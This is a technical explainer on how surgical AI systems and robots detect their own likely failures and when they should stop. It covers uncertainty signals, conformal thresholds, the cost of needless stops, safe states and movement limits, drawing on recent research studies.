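A stopping rule has to work during the operation, before reviewers can check the video for mistakes, so it needs a signal that tends to rise when the system's output is wrong. Developers can derive this signal from a model's confidence, disagreement between several models, or how unusual the current image is. The hardest cases are usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

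### Confidence from a single model

A model that labels tissue gives each possible label a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 100%:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for label *k*. If a pixel scores 5 for gallbladder, 2 for cystic duct and 1 for common bile duct, the share for gallbladder is about 94%. Developers often treat the highest share as the model's confidence. They can also calculate the entropy, which uses all the shares:

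$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one label has the whole 100%, and highest when every label has the same share.

Both measures take little computation because they need only one run of the model. But softmax output does not show when none of the labels fits. If a swab fills the picture, the shares for three kinds of tissue still add up to 100%, and one of them may be very high.

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) compared several more elaborate methods on medical images with realistic causes of failure, and none beat the highest softmax share. In three of the four tasks, a substantial share of wrong answers still got past the confidence check, so the comparison does not show that softmax is good enough for a stopping rule.

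When a system's output is an outline, developers have to combine the confidence values of thousands of pixels into one score that a rule can use. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that earlier research mostly studied either pixels or whole images and neglected this step. A plain average is a poor choice if it hides uncertainty at the edge, as happens with the pituitary overlay's confidence label.

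### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train for the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. Training pulls their outputs together on familiar cases. On unfamiliar ones it may not, so the outputs tend to scatter. For models that choose between labels, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes a measure that subtracts the models' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged shares:

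$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose two models estimate the probability that a structure is the cystic duct. If both give 50%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is 0. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, because it comes from the picture itself, and the second epistemic, because it comes from gaps in what the models have learned. The distinction matters in practice because cleaning the lens may resolve an ambiguous picture but will not fill a gap in the training data.

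Running five models takes about five times the computing power of running one. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single trained model. Software randomly switches off some of the network's units, runs the same input many times and measures how much the output varies:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t - \bar{y})^2$$

Here *T* is the number of runs, $\hat{y}_t$ is the output of run *t*, and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. However, every run uses a damaged copy of the network, which may perform worse than the original.

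Disagreement between the models also fails to reveal some errors. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, but not the part due to which data the developers happened to collect. Randomness in training was the larger part in its experiments. Still, if no training video showed a rare variant of the bile duct, all five models may give the same wrong answer when it appears.

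### The tissue experiment

In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on a da Vinci research robot that pulls tissue into a target shape. A camera captures the tissue's current shape, and five models each calculate how to move and rotate the instrument. The robot carries out the average of the five movements, then repeats the process. The researchers had trained the models on 11,566 simulated examples of deforming a soft box, with no data from real tissue.

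The ensemble succeeded in all 20 familiar trials, in which the robot held chicken muscle at a good point and the target needed only a simple movement. It succeeded in only one of 15 unfamiliar trials, in which the robot held the tissue at a poor point, the tissue had an unfamiliar shape, or the target needed several movements in sequence, such as lifting an edge and then folding it over.

To measure disagreement about position, Thompson and colleagues averaged the squared distance between each model's proposed movement $\hat{p}_i$ and the ensemble's average $\hat{p}$:

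$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{p}_i - \hat{p} \rVert^2$$

For rotation, they averaged the angle between each proposal and the ensemble's. They compared successful and failed trials using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Over 30 trials, the change in variance from one step to the next distinguished success from failure, but the raw variance hardly did.

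| Signal | Divergence for position | Divergence for rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw variance | 0.357 | 0.507 |
| Change in variance after the first step | 3.107 | 4.078 |

Disagreement between the models fell more steeply at the start of successful trials, probably because a first step that brings the tissue closer to its target makes the next proposals smaller and closer together. Raw variance also depends on the task, since a large movement leaves more room for the models to differ than a small one, even if every proposal is sound. The change in variance instead compares each trial with itself.

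The divergences are rough estimates because they come from only 30 trials. Thompson and colleagues also appear to have compared the two signals on the same trials that led them to prefer the second, which could exaggerate its advantage. Thresholds based on the second signal still worked fairly well in 40 further trials. A more basic limitation is that this signal doesn't exist until the robot has moved once, so it can't prevent a first movement that tears the tissue.

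The dropout version failed all ten of its trials, even though the cases were familiar. Thompson and colleagues conclude that ensembles give the stronger signal. But without any successes, the trials can't show whether the dropout signal distinguishes success from failure. They show only that dropout ruined this robot's movements. Thompson and colleagues tried switching off 25%, 50% or 75% of the units in the network's last layer, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

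### Dropped needles and moved cameras

In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble of models to insert a needle in a simulator. Each model is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements. They trained the models on about 100 demonstrations by a program with access to the needle's exact position. The robot follows the average of the models' proposals, and the uncertainty score is the largest value in their covariance, which measures how the proposals vary.

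A statistical test compares each score with scores from familiar runs. If a score is too unusual, the system is designed to return control to the surgeon. A separate safety filter limits the robot's movement in case the test misses a problem. In the experiments, however, Empleo and colleagues let the robot continue after an alarm to see what it would do.

When the needle dropped at step 8, the detector did not flag it until step 30, and the robot kept trying to suture without a needle in the meantime. The instrument and the practice tissue mostly hid the needle, so the camera image barely changed when it fell. Moving the camera to a poor angle changed the whole image, and the detector flagged the problem throughout.

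Moving the practice tissue before the needle went in often raised no alarm, which seems right because the training data included many tissue positions and the robot corrected its course. Moving the tissue after the needle had gone in created a situation absent from the models' training, and the score rose sharply.

The results do not give a detection rate. Empleo and colleagues ran the dropped-needle test 12 times but applied the detector to the highest score among the 12 runs, so an alarm at step 30 may reflect only the most uncertain run.

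The models in an ensemble can also produce different outputs when nothing is wrong. If half the models output a route to the left of an obstacle and half a route to the right, the variance is high although both routes are safe. Empleo and colleagues describe this as a known problem for calibrating the detector. It is also a problem for control, because the average of the two routes may lead straight into the obstacle.

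A larger comparison suggests that disagreement misses many failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested several signals on 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure in simulation and on a da Vinci research robot. One signal was adapted from Thompson and colleagues' change in variance. In the paper's own method, a world model learns from successful runs how the picture should change in response to the robot's commands. The method then scores how poorly the actual picture fits that expectation.

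| Failure | Failed runs | Caught by change in ensemble variance | Caught by world model, camera at the instrument's wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drops the needle | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Needle slips in the grip | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Blood obscures the view during needle pickup | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Camera picture freezes | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Stray needle enters the scene | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All 20 kinds | 320 | 103 (32.2%) | 306 (95.6%) |

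Both signals gave false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Ensemble disagreement probably missed the frozen camera because every model received the same outdated image and could propose the same unsuitable movement.

Huang and colleagues also measured the world model's uncertainty about what would happen next. With the same camera, this caught only 4.1% of failures. Comparing what happened with what should have happened was far more informative. This result may not hold for every world model, since *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports good results from a similar uncertainty score on cable-handling robots.

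The comparison is somewhat unfair to Thompson and colleagues. The adapted signal used three models instead of five and a different way of controlling the robot. Huang and colleagues also counted a failure as caught only if an alarm came after it had begun, so the early warnings the signal was designed to give did not count.

Huang and colleagues' own method caught only 46.2% of failures when it used a fixed camera further from the instrument. With the wrist camera, it caught 98.7% of the failures the researchers had induced but 87.8% of those that arose naturally. When they replayed the recordings at their original speed, the alarm came on average about a second after the failure began, which may be soon enough for a slipping needle but not for a blade beside an artery.

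### Distance from the training data

A simpler way to detect an unusual picture is to measure how far it lies from the training pictures. A network first converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The Mahalanobis distance then compares a new embedding *z* with the training average *μ*:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

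The matrix Σ describes how the training embeddings vary. If the embedding were a single number, *D* would be its distance from the average in standard deviations.

This distance treats the training data as one bell-shaped cluster. Surgical video may form several clusters, for example one before dissection and one after. An unusual image that falls between them could then be closer to the overall average than any ordinary image. Ward and colleagues describe alternatives that measure the distance to the nearest safe example or to the centre of the nearest cluster.

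All of these methods depend on the embedding. If it captures colour but not shape, a change in lighting will raise an alarm but a misplaced clip will not. Ward and colleagues note a related problem. Models that estimate how probable an image is can give an abnormal image a high probability because they respond more to patterns among neighbouring pixels than to content.

An image's distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar the image is, which is different from whether the system is wrong. An overlay may work well when an unfamiliar brand of instrument is in view, and may fail on an image that looks ordinary.

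### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

None of these signals comes with an obvious cut-off. Conformal prediction sets one using calibration cases that developers keep out of training. It assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that any order of them would be equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the others. As *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, if there are *N* calibration scores and no ties, the chance that the new score is no higher than the *k*-th lowest is:

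$$P\left(s_{N+1} \le s_{(k)}\right) = \frac{k}{N+1}$$

Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs for each task and set the alarm threshold at the highest score from any of them. A new successful run therefore has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of triggering a false alarm, regardless of which signal is used or how its scores are distributed.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Huang and colleagues calibrated the ensemble signal the same way, and it still missed two-thirds of the failures. The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets they might have collected. With only 19 runs per set, about one set in seven would give a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 10%.

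Conformal prediction can also put a range around an output. If $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and *Q* is an error that roughly a share 1 − α of calibration cases did not exceed, then:

$$P\left(\hat{y} - Q \le y \le \hat{y} + Q\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

*Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues, 2025) applied this to videos of pituitary surgery, predicting where an instrument would move over the next eight frames. With a target of 70%, the predicted range of directions contained the true one 69.8% of the time, but the range was 112° wide, almost a third of a circle. Combining it with a 70% range for distance gave a region that was right about both only 43.8% of the time. A standard correction raised this to 67.8% by widening the range of directions to 212°, more than half a circle, which gives a surgeon or a robot very little to act on.

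Outlines can grow in the same way. *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks* (Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert, 2026) used a conformal method to limit the average share of a structure that an outline misses. For the heart's right ventricle on MRI, the standard version hardly changed the outline's size when the limit was 20%. At 5%, the outline grew to about 20 times its size. The paper's own method, which uses similarities between parts of the image, kept it to about three times. An overlay that large around a bile duct would cover much of the tissue the surgeon needs to see.

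The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) found that coverage fell below its target on tissue slides from other hospitals and when the proportion of tumour images changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, coverage fell to 22–25%, against a target of 90%, in a different group of patients.

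A new camera or a series of more difficult patients could have a similar effect in surgery. This is a weakness for a stopping rule, because the guarantee is least likely to hold for out-of-distribution cases, which most need to trigger the rule. Successive video frames are also too alike to count as separate cases. Ward and colleagues therefore take one score from each whole run, but developers then need many runs rather than many frames.

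Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. Mehrtens and colleagues met their overall coverage target for photographs of skin conditions, but coverage was higher than necessary for harmless moles and too low for melanoma.

In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) found the same problem in gallbladder surgery. Their software either confirms the critical view of safety before the first clip or asks the surgeon to keep checking. They calibrated it to confirm no more than 10% of videos in which the view was inadequate. In 39 test videos, one of three experts judged the view adequate but the other two did not. The software wrongly confirmed eight of these (21%).

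A stricter rule, which applied the 10% limit separately to disputed videos, wrongly confirmed only two, but it also reduced the share of adequate views confirmed in time from 35% to 10%. About half of its confirmations were still of inadequate views, partly because most of the videos never showed an adequate one. Enforcing a 10% limit for a group with 90% certainty requires at least 22 calibration cases from that group, which may be hard to collect for rare anatomy.

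### Why uncertainty misses failures in degraded video

Smoke, blur and poor light can make a model outline a surgical instrument wrongly without making it less confident. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) built an external monitor for such a model. The monitor uses 22 measurements, including the model's confidence, the outline's shape, its change since the previous frame, and the image's sharpness and brightness, to estimate the risk that the outline overlaps too little with the correct one.

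The researchers tested the monitor on robotic surgery video to which they had added blur, noise, compression, or changes in brightness or contrast. They did not test it on smoke, although smoke was part of their motivation. They compared the monitor with entropy using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed frame gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 for guessing).

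| Test | Monitor | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original video | 0.793 | 0.483 |
| Kinds of degradation absent from the monitor's training | 0.814 | 0.481 |
| Degraded frames only | 0.946 | 0.594 |
| Another outlining model, SAM2 | 0.930 | 0.988 |

Testing on degraded frames alone is important because a monitor could otherwise score well just by recognising bad pictures, including those where the outline is still correct.

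Entropy did worse than guessing on noisy frames (0.319) and on frames with altered brightness (0.331), so failed outlines usually had lower entropy than correct ones. Degradation can make an image unlike the training data while the model's pixel probabilities stay close to 0 or 1. For example, if an instrument disappears into a dark area, the model may label the whole area as background with almost complete confidence.

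Confidence was still useful as an input to a trained monitor. It accounted for 57.9% of the weight in the monitor's estimates, and a monitor that also used the other measurements performed only modestly better than one trained on confidence alone. For SAM2, whose failures did come with high uncertainty, plain entropy was the better signal. Developers therefore can't assume that a signal that works for one model will work for another.

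The monitor is not ready for an operating room. With a single threshold, it gave false alarms on 40.4% of correctly outlined frames at the middle level of degradation. The same threshold missed 10% of failures overall but 50.5% of those at the mildest level, where a failed frame presumably looks most like a normal one. Separate thresholds for each level evened out the misses but raised false alarms from 17.6% to 34.2% of degraded frames. They also require knowing how degraded the picture is. The test video came from only three operations, so even the AUROC of 0.793 on the original video has a confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.99.

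### When a model is confidently wrong

A monitor can measure signs of degraded video, but it may find none in a sharp, well-lit picture of misleading anatomy. For example, inflammation can pull the common bile duct against the gallbladder, where it looks like the cystic duct. The softmax share for cystic duct may be high, an ensemble trained on the same videos may give the same answer, and dropout may barely change it. The embedding lies close to those of real cystic ducts because the picture resembles them, and the outline will pass a conformal threshold if the calibration cases contained few ducts like this one.

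*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, shows part of this problem with a small artificial dataset. When every model in an ensemble had the same systematic error, the ensemble's estimated epistemic uncertainty was low even though its predictions were wrong. Averaging more models of the same kind would not help, because they would share the error.

Better accuracy may not help either. Among the 11 models that Xiang and colleagues compared during development, the more accurate ones tended to wrongly confirm more of the disputed videos. The correlation was 0.89, though its confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. Xiang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. A more accurate model reproduces expert judgment more closely, so when developers allow a fixed number of false confirmations, the inadequate views it confirms are the ones that look most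 convincing to experts.

Those are also the views most likely to convince the surgeon. A second model examining the same picture could make the same mistake, so a better safeguard is information from another source, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts taken during the operation. But a surgeon has little reason to ask for an X-ray when the system's high-confidence outline matches their own reading of the anatomy.

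## Setting the stopping threshold and choosing a safe state

Developers have to decide how high a system's uncertainty signal can rise before the system stops. Raising this threshold leads to more missed stops, in which the system carries on and fails, but fewer needless stops, in which it would have succeeded if it had continued. Developers also have to choose the safe state the system enters when it stops, such as holding still or hiding an overlay, though no state is safe at every moment of an operation.

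### Weighing missed stops against needless ones

Thompson and colleagues, whose robot pulls tissue into a target shape, treat the threshold as a choice between two causes of failure. A missed stop is a failure in itself. A needless stop can cause a failure elsewhere, because it takes the surgeon's attention away from another problem, patient or robot. If *P* is the probability that a needless stop does this, the best rule minimises:

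$$\text{cost} = \text{missed stops} + P \times \text{needless stops}$$

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single decision. Suppose the robot has a probability *q* of failing if it continues. Continuing costs *q* failures on average, and stopping costs (1 − *q*) × *P*, so stopping is better when:

$$q > \frac{P}{1+P}$$

The robot should stop when the risk of failure reaches 1% if *P* is 0.01, or 33% if *P* is 0.5. Few systems can estimate *q* well enough to apply this rule directly. Thompson and colleagues instead looked for thresholds that gave acceptable rates of both errors in 30 trials, without assigning a value to *P*. Their positional rule stops the robot if the five models' disagreement about position falls by less than 0.310 after the first movement. Their rotational rule does the same for disagreement about rotation, with a threshold of 0.487.

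They then ran 20 trials on beef, in 10 of which the robot would have failed on its own.

| Rule | Missed stops | Needless stops | Cost | Cost if *P* = 0.1 | Cost if *P* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 1 | 1 | 1 + *P* | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Rotational | 0 | 3 | 3*P* | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The rotational rule is better when 3*P* is less than 1 + *P*, that is, when *P* is below 0.5. This result depends on a single trial. If the rotational rule had also missed one failure, the positional rule would have been better at any *P* above 0. In 20 trials on chicken, the positional rule was better whatever the value of *P*. It missed one failure and stopped needlessly three times, while the rotational rule missed two and stopped needlessly five times.

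Engineers usually call a rule "conservative" if it stops the system readily. Thompson and colleagues use the word this way for a task with two robot arms, where the positional rule stopped the robot in seven of ten trials although only one trial needed a stop. The rotational rule stopped it only in that trial. On beef, the positional rule stopped the robot less often than the rotational rule, so a threshold can be conservative for one task and lax for another. Stopping more often is also not always safer. If *P* were 0.8, the rotational rule would lead to more failures on beef than the positional rule, even though it caught all of the robot's own failures.

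Researchers have to measure *P* in people rather than work it out from the robot's own data, because it depends on what the surgeon is doing when the robot stops, how experienced they are and how many other things need their attention. In a simulator, researchers could trigger false stops at random moments and compare the errors that follow with errors in similar periods without a stop.

Feuerbacher's experiment with trainees gives a very rough idea of how much an interruption raises the risk of a major error, though none of its disturbances was a robot stopping. Six disturbances per simulated operation raised the number of procedures with a major error from one in 18 to eight in 18. If all six contributed equally, each added about 6 percentage points to the risk. If only the two that were questions did harm, each added about 19.

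The formula also gives a failure elsewhere in the operation the same weight as the robot's own, although a bleed could be far worse than badly positioned tissue. It assigns no penalty to correct stops, even though they interrupt the surgeon too.

### What the 95% success rate includes

Thompson and colleagues report that their system succeeded in 95% of the 40 trials, compared with 47.5% for the robot without a stopping rule. They count a trial as a success if either the robot finished the task or a person finished it by remote control after a stop. Their counts allow a fuller comparison, including a rule that stops the robot if either signal crosses its threshold.

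| Rule | Robot finished alone | Person finished after a needed stop | Person finished after a needless stop | Missed stops | System success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 19 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 47.5% |
| Positional | 15 | 19 | 4 | 2 | 95% |
| Rotational | 11 | 19 | 8 | 2 | 95% |
| Either signal | 10 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 97.5% |

With the positional rule, the robot finished fewer tasks alone than it would have without any rule. The whole improvement in success rate came from the 23 tasks that a person completed. A system that stopped on every task would reach 100% success if the person never failed, so a high success rate does not show that the threshold is good.

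The paper also reports that the positional rule still allowed the robot to work autonomously in about 78.9% (15 of 19) of the trials in which it could have succeeded. The robot ran without a stop in 17 of all 40 trials (42.5%), and two of those 17 failed.

The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes tracking the success rate alongside the intervention rate, which it defines as the average share of time steps in which the robot has stopped or is asking for help. If the intervention rate is counted by task instead, it was 57.5% for Thompson and colleagues' robot with the positional rule and 72.5% with the either-signal rule. The either-signal rule prevented one more failure but stopped the robot six more times. It is the better choice only if *P* is below 0.2.

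### How the failure rate changes the best threshold

A robot that fails at more than half of its tasks is far from ready for patients. Suppose a better one failed at only 5%, and the rules still missed the same share of failures and needlessly stopped the same share of successes. In 1,000 tasks, the results would be:

| Rule | Missed stops | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 50 | 0 |
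| Positional | 4.8 | 200 |
| Either signal | 2.4 | 450 |

The either-signal rule would now be better than the positional rule only if *P* were below about 0.01, instead of 0.2. If *P* were above about 0.23, even the positional rule would cause more failures than it prevented. So as a robot improves, developers have to raise the threshold or find a better signal.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out a similar limit for simulated robots outside surgery. If *p* is the share of tasks that would fail, then:

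$$\text{highest affordable rate of needless stops} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{average saving per failure}}{\text{cost of a needless stop}}$$

In the main tests, a stop meant resetting the scene and starting again. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failing attempt immediately could stop only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts before these false stops outweighed the benefit of catching failures. The limit was low because a failed attempt led to a reset anyway, so stopping it early saved only time.

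A surgical stop may prevent an injury, which makes a higher rate of needless stops worth accepting. Thompson and colleagues assume that each correct stop prevents one failure and each needless stop is as bad as *P* failures. If 5% of tasks would fail and the detector caught them all, developers could accept needless stops in up to about 53% of successful tasks when *P* is 0.1, or about 11% when *P* is 0.5.

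A stop also has to come while the problem can still be corrected. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed robot runs from saved moments and tried different responses. In one group of 66 failures, 14 contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. Also allowing a fixed recovery movement, in which the robot paused and backed away, raised the number to 34. In other groups, the same movement reduced the chance of success. An accurate alarm can therefore be worthless if it comes too late or prompts the wrong response.

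Huang and colleagues set their threshold from successful runs alone, so they didn't have to estimate how harmful each kind of error is, but the resulting limit on false alarms doesn't account for those harms. A surgeon might accept a false alarm in one run out of five when a blade is beside an artery, but find one in 50 irritating when the robot is picking up a needle.

### How frequent stops affect load and trust

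At each stop, the surgeon has to pause their own work, figure out what the robot was doing, and then finish the task or restart the robot. Frequent stops therefore add interruptions and cognitive load. They may also raise *P*, because a surgeon with little mental capacity left is more likely to make a mistake after the next stop.

Like false alerts, needless stops also teach surgeons to expect nothing to be wrong. In the example with 5% failures, the positional rule would stop the robot about 245 times in 1,000 tasks, and only 45 of those stops (18%) would be correct. A surgeon may start restarting the robot without checking. If a dismissed stop leads to the same failure as a missed one, the cost becomes:

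$$\text{cost} = \text{missed stops} + \text{dismissed correct stops} + P \times \text{needless stops}$$

Suppose surgeons dismissed 20% of the positional rule's correct stops. That would add nine failures to the five the rule missed, for a total of about 14. With the either-signal rule, only about 10% of stops would be correct. If surgeons therefore dismissed 30% of the correct ones, the total would be about 17, so the either-signal rule would protect patients less even though it misses fewer failures, and even with a *P* of 0. These dismissal rates are invented, but they show why developers cannot choose a threshold from recorded data alone.

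Rare stops have the opposite effect, because a surgeon who trusts the robot watches it less closely.

Developers can prevent some needless stops by requiring faults to persist. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists needless stops as a hazard because they interrupt the work and may worry the patient. For stops caused by brief sensor glitches, it suggests setting a minimum time that a fault must last before it can stop the robot. For accidental stop commands, it suggests requiring a deliberate action to stop and explicit confirmation to resume. Confirmation makes it harder to dismiss a stop by accident, though a surgeon in a hurry may confirm without looking. A minimum duration also delays correct stops, so it must be much shorter than the time in which the robot could cause harm.

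A threshold that works in simulation may also fail in physical tests. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes software that predicts when a robot will fail to steer a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, the software detected 99.3–100% of failures. In physical models, the predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs and frequently passed the 50% threshold for a warning. The paper concludes that these false warnings could increase the operator's workload or cause unnecessary withdrawal of the wire.

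### Comparing safe states

An overlay can stop by disappearing, since the surgeon still has the ordinary view. A robot has more ways to stop, and each can cause harm in the wrong situation.

| Safe state | When it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the overlay | The surgeon can identify the anatomy without it | The surgeon takes the missing outline to mean that no duct is there |
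| Hold still | The instrument is clear of tissue or holds it loosely | Breathing moves the tissue against a fixed needle or blade |
| Release | The robot is pulling too hard | A clamped vessel starts to bleed, or a needle falls out of view |
| Withdraw | A wire can go back the way it came | A curved needle tears the tissue on its way out |
| Slow down | The movement is correct but the risk is rising | The robot is moving in the wrong direction |
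| Hand over | A surgeon is watching and ready | The surgeon is busy or does not know what the robot was doing |

A robot can use different safe states for different problems. *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) describes a thin tube that an external magnet guides into the opening of the bile and pancreatic ducts. The tube advances more slowly as its tip moves out of line with the opening, and halts when the misalignment exceeds 3° or the camera loses a marker it needs. If the tip's measured direction differs from the expected direction by more than 3° for four control cycles in a row, the robot returns the magnet to the last position where the two directions agreed. The emergency button freezes the robot where it is.

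The humanoid assistant in *RoboAssist* (2026) slows down as it approaches the surgeon's working area. If someone comes unexpectedly close while it is handing over an object, it stops the handover and moves away. A separate monitor can trigger a latched stop, which blocks all movement until someone outside the system restarts it. Latching prevents a robot from starting and stopping repeatedly when a signal hovers around its threshold, but it makes every needless stop longer.

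If an instrument delivers current, a safe state has to cut that current as well as stop the movement. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026), a robot cuts tumours out of model kidneys with a needle electrode, which passes a current into the material and heats it at the point of contact. The supervisor can trigger a controlled stop of the arms within 8 milliseconds, but the software cannot control the electrical generator, so an assistant has to pull out a cable to cut the power. If the arms stopped first, the current would keep burning the same spot.

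McDonough, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research*, built a device that lets software switch the current on and off but gives priority to the surgeon's foot pedals. It also records whether each command came from the surgeon or the software. If an injury happened during an operation, this record could help researchers work out who was in control at the time.

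### When halting is dangerous

Bleeding is the clearest case in which a robot may do harm by stopping. Blood can make the robot's camera images unfamiliar, which may trigger a stopping rule that responds to such images. If a suction arm stops for this reason, more blood collects and the surgeon takes over with a worse view than the robot had. If a robot stops with a clip half closed on an artery, the artery may keep bleeding while the surgeon finds the controls.

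A safe state is difficult to choose when a needle is in tissue, because holding the needle rigidly may tear the tissue as the patient breathes, releasing it may mean losing the needle, and pulling it back may widen the hole. The least harmful choice may be to hold the needle loosely enough to move with the tissue until the surgeon takes over, or to complete the last few millimetres of a stitch that is already going well.

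Developers therefore need to choose, with surgeons' advice, a safe state for each step of an operation rather than one for the whole robot, and to test each state separately from the detector. The paper on wire navigation linked a persistently high predicted risk to automatic withdrawal of the wire, but it states that this does not establish that withdrawal is safe or beneficial.

### Hard limits on movement

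A control barrier function limits what a robot can do whether or not the robot is uncertain. Developers define a safe region and a function *h* that is positive inside it, zero at its edge and negative outside. A filter then adjusts any command that would take the instrument across the edge.

Empleo and colleagues used an egg-shaped region, an ellipsoid, around the place where a robot was stitching. Its purpose was to stop the robot from pulling the needle out violently and tearing the wound. If *D* is the instrument's position relative to the centre of the region, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the distances from the centre to the edge in three directions, then:

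$$h = 1 - \left(\frac{D_x}{a}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{D_y}{b}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{D_z}{c}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{outward speed} \le \alpha h$$

The constant *α* determines how abruptly the filter slows the instrument. For example, with a sphere of radius 10 mm and an *α* of 4 mm per second, the instrument can move outwards at up to 3 mm per second when it is 5 mm from the centre, 0.76 mm per second at 9 mm, and not at all at the edge. The filter does not restrict movement along the edge or back towards the centre, so the robot can often continue its task without stopping or interrupting the surgeon.

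The mathematical guarantee depends on the robot closely following the filtered speed. Huang and colleagues note that the actual movement of cable-driven surgical instruments can differ from the commanded movement. Empleo and colleagues could not run the filter live in their simulator, so they applied it afterwards to a recorded needle path. The filter kept the needle inside the region, but this test does not show how it would perform on a physical robot in moving tissue.

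Someone also has to place the region correctly. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bone-surgery robot that locates the tool by camera and physically resists when the surgeon pushes it across a boundary. The paper stresses that such boundaries need reliable perception. If the camera's estimate of the tool's position is off by 3 mm, the boundary the robot enforces will be too. The filter also cannot detect whether the robot is stitching the right tissue.

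A hard limit can also prevent the robot from reaching a safe state. A barrier that stops the robot from pulling a needle out would also block an emergency withdrawal. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the filter could stay active while the surgeon controls the robot by hand, but a surgeon who needs to leave the region quickly would then have to know how to turn it off.

### Planned checkpoints

Developers can also make the robot pause at fixed points, whether or not anything seems wrong. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Potential*, tested this in four patients with an aneurysm in the abdominal aorta, the body's main artery. Surgeons treat these aneurysms by passing a fabric-covered tube, called a stent graft, through an artery in the groin and opening it inside the weakened section. The researchers divided the procedure into steps and calculated the distance and speed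 of each movement from the patient's scan. After each step, the robot waited for the surgeon to press a button before starting the next.

The robot could have run the steps continuously, but Liang and colleagues added the confirmations for ethical and safety reasons. Between checkpoints, a stopping rule halted the robot if resistance exceeded 2 newtons. The team set this limit high enough for devices to advance smoothly and low enough to avoid puncturing the vessel, the same trade-off as in setting an uncertainty threshold. The surgeon could also override the robot at any time and later return it to automatic mode.

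All four procedures succeeded without extra manual intervention during the automatic steps. Surgeons still loaded the devices and guided a wire into the second branch of the graft by hand. None of the patients had the difficult anatomy that makes this operation risky. Liang and colleagues compare their result with another vascular robot, for which earlier studies reported manual intervention in 5.9–7.4% of cases, and over 15% in some with automated movements. If the true rate were 15%, a series of four patients would still have no interventions about half the time.

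A checkpoint gives the surgeon a predictable moment to look, usually at a natural break, so it should be less disruptive than an unexpected stop. It also works when the robot assigns high confidence to a wrong action, provided the surgeon can see the mistake. But surgeons find nothing wrong at almost every checkpoint, so they may begin to approve steps automatically.

Kilmer and colleagues used checkpoints more intensively. Their robot showed its plan before every cut and could not proceed until a supervisor approved it. Over eight procedures, the robot made 77 cuts and removed every tumour completely, and the supervisor made it re-plan 20 times. Procedures averaged 12 minutes, so the supervisor made roughly one decision a minute. Kilmer and colleagues did not establish how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm.

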